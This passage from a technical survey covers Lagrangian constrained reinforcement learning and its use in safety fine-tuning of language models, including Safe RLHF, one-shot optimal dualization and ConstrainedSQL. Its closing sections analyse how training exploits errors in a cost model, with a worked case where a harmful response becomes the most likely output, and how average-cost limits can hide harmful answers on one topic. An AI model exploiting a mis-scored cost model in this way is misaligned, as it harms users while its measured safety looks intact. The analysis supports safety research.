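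The method has no multiplier that could lag behind the policy or grow without bound. But the update does not respond to cost as the policy approaches the limit, and near the limit an estimation error of a few contacts can reverse the update's direction. The guarantee covers a policy drawn at random from those that passed the cost check, not the last iterate.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that CRPO's analysis covers lookup tables and, under further assumptions, two-layer networks. CRPO's proof is therefore closer to deep learning than most of the others here. In Zhang and colleagues' SAC-ALaM experiments, however, CRPO had trouble meeting the limit even on the simpler goal tasks and violated it severely on the button tasks. Those runs lasted 4 million steps, less than half the usual length in Safety Gym, which puts methods that need fresh data at a disadvantage.

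### Which gains other groups have reproduced

Among the newer devices, the quadratic penalty has the broadest support for its damping effect, with evidence from three groups. Dai and colleagues observed the effect in APPO, and Wu and colleagues found that their CAL algorithm oscillated severely without the penalty. Zhang and colleagues adapted APPO's penalty to SAC for comparison with SAC-ALaM. The penalty partly reduced oscillation but often lowered the final return, so APPO's higher returns did not carry over to the SAC version.

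Optimistic steps reduced oscillation in ReLOAD and in Ding and colleagues' OPG-PD, but only the ReLOAD experiments used deep networks. The evidence for regression on multipliers, adaptive policy learning rates, ADRC and Structural Dual Adaptation comes from the teams that proposed them. Jiaming Ji, who led the work on Safety-Gymnasium, is an author of both ADRC and APPO.

The older PID rule has done well as a baseline in other groups' papers. In HASARD's archived runs, it earned more reward than the ordinary multiplier in all 18 settings, mostly at a similar cost. In the ADRC tests, it had a lower violation rate than the ordinary multiplier in seven of eight comparisons. Spoor and colleagues' results were less favourable, but they used a proportional gain of almost zero.

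Violation rates are harder to compare when methods penalise cost below the limit. APPO and Structural Dual Adaptation both do this, and ADRC can when the agent starts with a low cost. An ordinary multiplier trained against a limit of 20 instead of 25 would also exceed 25 less often. Comparing each new method with that baseline at equal return would show how much of its advantage comes from better control and how much from aiming for a lower cost.

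## Language models trained under a Lagrangian constraint

Most of these devices add damping that the constrained problem lacks. The usual objective for fine-tuning a language model already contains some, in the form of a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The policy π is now the language model itself, which reads a prompt x and writes a response y. If we treat the whole response as one action, each prompt is a bandit problem with an enormous number of actions. One learned model scores the helpfulness of the response, r(x, y), and another scores its harmfulness, c(x, y). Training then tries to solve

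maximise E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) subject to E[c] ≤ d.

The reference π_ref is usually the model before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over prompts, measures how far the response probabilities have moved from those of π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty on that divergence.

### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) brought the primal-dual loop to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Safe RLHF*. They started from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. Crowdworkers ranked its responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each one safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. The researchers used the rankings and labels to train a reward model and a cost model, where a cost above zero means that a response is harmful.

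The policy update is the one in PPO-Lagrangian, but the multiplier update works on the logarithm of λ:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(Ĵ_C − d),

where Ĵ_C is a moving average of the cost model's scores. This rule keeps λ positive without clipping, but a small λ reacts slowly. Suppose the average cost stays 5 above the limit. With the α of 0.01 from the first round of training, λ takes about 180 updates to rise from 0.1 to 1 and only about 20 to rise from 1 to 10.

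Dai and colleagues also put half of the reference penalty in the reward and half in the cost. The total weight on the penalty is then β(1 + λ)/2. With their β of 0.1, that is 0.1 at λ = 1 and 0.55 at λ = 10. If training converges, it solves the constrained problem for a penalty weight that depends on the final λ.

After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The multiplier accounts for only part of the drop, because the team also collected new data and retrained both scoring models in each round, and added adversarial prompts from the second round on.

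Safe RLHF compared its loop, which adjusts the penalty weight λ during training, with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. Weights of 5 or more and of 0.5 or less improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than the loop did. With exact optimisation, a loop that settles at some λ ends on the best policy for that fixed weight, so it should have no advantage over training with that weight throughout. The grid may have been too coarse to include that weight, or the changing λ may have led training to a better policy.

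### Why each multiplier has one best policy

For a single prompt and a fixed λ, define

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) exp((r(y) − λc(y))/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives r − λc = β ln(π_λ/π_ref) + β ln Z. We substitute this into the objective for any policy π:

E_π[r − λc] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π_λ).

The first term on the right does not depend on π, and the last divergence is zero only when π equals π_λ. So π_λ is the only best policy. The dual function and its derivatives, averaged over prompts, are

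D(λ) = β E[ln Z] + λd,

D′(λ) = d − E[c] under π_λ,

D″(λ) = E[Var(c)]/β under π_λ.

The dual function is smooth, without the corner it has in the two-action problem. If the optimal multiplier λ* is positive, D′(λ*) is zero, so the single policy π_λ* has an expected cost of exactly d and no mixture policy is necessary. The penalty has the same effect as the entropy bonus in the two-action problem, but developers want the penalty for its own sake, so they have no reason to shrink β towards zero.

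Since D″ is never negative, the expected cost never increases as λ rises. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) shows the same pattern in a method that samples several responses from an unchanged model and returns the one with the highest r − λc. With both Llama and Qwen models, the average cost exceeded the limit when λ was below λ*, and the responses were less helpful than they needed to be when λ was above it.

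### Two responses to one prompt

Suppose the model can either answer a risky question, with reward 1 and cost 1, or refuse, with reward 0 and cost 0. The reference does each half the time, and the limit on expected cost is 0.2. The best policy for a given λ answers with probability

p = σ((1 − λ)/β).

Without the reference penalty, this is the two-action problem with a lower limit, and no multiplier makes p = 0.2 the unique optimum of the Lagrangian. Adding the penalty makes it the unique optimum at λ* = 1 + β ln 4.

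| β | λ* | Expected cost at λ* | Expected cost if λ is 0.05 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.39 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 1.14 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.20 | 0.97 |

How much the penalty helps depends on β. At β = 0.01 the solution is still unique, but a small error in λ makes the model answer almost every time. If training finds the best policy for each λ, gradient descent on λ converges for any step size below 8β, which is 0.8 at β = 0.1 and 0.08 at β = 0.01.

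### Finding λ before training

The formula for D contains only the reference model and the two scores, so the optimal multiplier can be calculated before any training. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, do this in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The reference model writes 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts.
2. **Score.** The reward and cost models score every response.
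3. **Solve.** A standard optimiser finds the λ that minimises the estimate of D.
4. **Train once.** The language model trains with λ fixed. The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses marked better and worse. The scores r − λc determine the marks.

The multiplier does not change in response to the policy, so the two cannot oscillate. Huang and colleagues tested eight safety targets on the same Alpaca model that Dai's team used. The calculation predicted the safety scores of the trained models well, and the models nearly met their targets. Huang and colleagues used the same cost model to set λ and to score the responses, so their experiment tests the optimisation, not whether the responses were harmless.

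The estimate of λ settled after about 600 prompts. It was too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially for strict targets. A likely reason is that small samples miss rare safe responses. If a prompt's only safe response has a probability of 1% under the reference model, a batch of 128 responses misses it 28% of the time, which makes safety look harder to achieve than it is.

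A multiplier chosen in advance also cannot correct for a network that fails to reach π_λ. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) describes a 2025 method by Botong Zhang and others that repeats the dual step, retraining the model after each adjustment of λ. The method's theory centres on the error that arises because a network cannot represent every policy.

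### ConstrainedSQL

The same error appears in the bound in *ConstrainedSQL* (Chen, Pham and colleagues, 2025). *ConstrainedSQL* trains models to turn questions into database queries. The reward is 1 if the query returns the right result. Each of the five constraints requires at least 95% of responses to have a particular property, such as correct formatting or a query that runs.

Let P* be the best constrained value that the network can reach and D* the dual value. Then

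0 ≤ D* − P* ≤ (β + B + B‖λ‖₁)ν.

B bounds the reward and constraint scores, and ‖λ‖₁ is the sum of the optimal multipliers for a slightly tightened problem. The network can approximate every policy to within ν, in both response probabilities and the reference penalty. With β = 0.1, B = 1, ‖λ‖₁ = 5 and ν = 0.01, the gap is at most 0.061.

Paternain's similar bound for robots has a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is missing here because a whole response counts as one action. Response length affects ν instead, because small errors in the probability of each token (a word or word fragment) can add up over a response. For a 300-token response, guaranteeing ν = 0.01 from the token errors alone requires keeping the error per token to about 0.00003.

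The theorem also assumes that some network exceeds every threshold by more than Bν. No network can exceed a 95% threshold by more than 5 percentage points, so with B = 1 the assumption fails once ν reaches 0.05.

Chen and colleagues combine the multiplier update with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and scores each by how many standard deviations its reward lies above the group's average. It needs no critic, so it avoids the bias that critics acquire by learning from their own predictions.

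With 5,000 training examples, the paper's 7-billion-parameter model scored 85.2% and 86.7% on the two parts of the Spider benchmark, compared with published scores of 84.5% and 86.1% for SQL-R1, which uses hand-designed rewards. SQL-R1 scored higher on the BIRD benchmark, 63.1% to 61.9%. During training, the reward and all five constraint scores improved and then levelled off, but the paper does not plot the multipliers. Its bound does not establish whether the loop converges.

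If GRPO combines reward and costs before dividing by the standard deviation, raising one multiplier changes the divisor and hence the weight of every other term, according to Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They instead standardise the reward and each cost separately, then apply the multipliers. This kept models closer to their limits in a grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task.

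Standardising the reward and cost separately changes what λ means. If the reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the cost, a violation that occurs in 1% of responses, has one of 0.1, standardising makes the cost count five times as much relative to the reward. λ then no longer measures the trade-off between them in their original units. The gradient rescaling in Spoor's study has the same effect. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their update does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian.

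### Multipliers during training

In Safe RLHF, the multiplier λ fell once the model met its limit. Du and colleagues report that λ behaved similarly in their method, rising while the cost exceeded the limit and falling afterwards.

Rajput and Vogelstein (2026) give a more detailed record in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*. They used PPO-Lagrangian to train a 7-billion-parameter coding model that could ask questions about unclear tasks, with a limit on the average number of questions per task. At limits of 0.5 and 0.75, λ rose early and then settled. At 1.0 it was positive only some of the time, and at 1.5 and 2.0 it stayed near zero. The theory predicts a λ near zero when the limit does not bind, as would be expected here because the untrained model asked only 0.86 questions per task.

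The model never met a limit of zero questions in 80 rounds. No policy is strictly feasible at that limit, as with a limit of zero collisions. With a limit of 0.25, the trained model asked too many questions in the final test. With a limit of 0.75, the two runs averaged 0.72 and 0.78 questions, and both passed more of the hidden code tests than the untrained model (about 75% and 76%, against 69%).

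Rajput and Vogelstein attribute unstable multiplier updates and differences between runs to the small batches, which had 32 episodes per round. If the number of questions per episode has a standard deviation of 0.6, the average over 32 episodes has a standard error of 0.11, nearly half the distance between neighbouring limits.

Convergence theorems for such loops are recent. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves global convergence at polynomial rates without a fitted reward model, and notes that support for existing methods was mostly experimental. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses optimistic steps, as ReLOAD does, to obtain a convergence guarantee for the final model.

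Neither kind of guarantee ensures that the model stays within its limits during training. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (November 2026) sets a stricter goal. Every policy run during training, including the slightly altered copies used to collect feedback, must satisfy all the harmlessness limits.

### When the cost model is wrong

These results all treat the cost model's score as the true cost or assume its errors are small. In Safe RLHF, the cost model's safe-or-unsafe classification matched the human label for 96% of test responses in the first round and about 85% in the next two. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint.

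Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the true violation is at most proportional to the cost model's error. But they measure that error on responses from the reference model, and training changes which responses are common. Suppose the reference model writes one harmful response with probability 0.0001. Its true cost is 10, but the cost model scores every response 0. The reward model rates the harmful response 1 point higher than the rest. The measured cost is zero, so λ stays at zero. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the harmful response's relative weight by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and its probability rises to 69%.

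The true average cost is then 6.9, although the error by Huang's measure is only about 0.14. The bound can still hold, but only with a constant of about 50. A larger β would make the harmful response less likely, with a probability of only 0.03% at β = 1. As with cost critics, optimisation raises the probability of responses whose cost the model underestimates.

### Harmful responses within the limit

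Even with a perfect cost model, the constraint limits only the average cost. Dai and colleagues first required every response to have a cost of at most zero, but replaced this with a limit on the average because the original was hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. In the second and third rounds they tightened the limit to −3. A model could meet that limit with 90% of its responses at −5 and 10% at +15, even though the responses at +15 would be clearly harmful.

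The closed-form policy cannot rule out high-cost responses. Between two responses with equal reward, a cost difference of Δ reduces the relative probability of the higher-cost one by a factor of exp(λΔ/β). This factor can be huge but is finite, so any response with nonzero probability under the reference policy remains possible.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that enforcing the limit on every response would make training brittle, because the worst response would dominate it. The paper instead limits the average cost, replacing the learned multiplier with a fixed weight on max(0, J_C − d), so reducing the average below the limit does not improve the objective. It claims that this guarantees a single policy meets the limit, whereas a Lagrangian method could guarantee this only for an average of policies. With a reference penalty and exact optimisation, however, the Lagrangian method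 also produces a single policy, π_λ*, that meets the limit.

Scoring each response as 0 or 1, as ConstrainedSQL does, turns the limit into a maximum failure rate, which is easier to interpret. It also stops one very safe response from offsetting a very harmful one, but failures can still cluster on one type of prompt. If 5% of prompts ask about weapons and the limit allows 5% of responses to be harmful, a model can meet the limit even if it gives a harmful answer to every weapons question, provided it gives none to other prompts.
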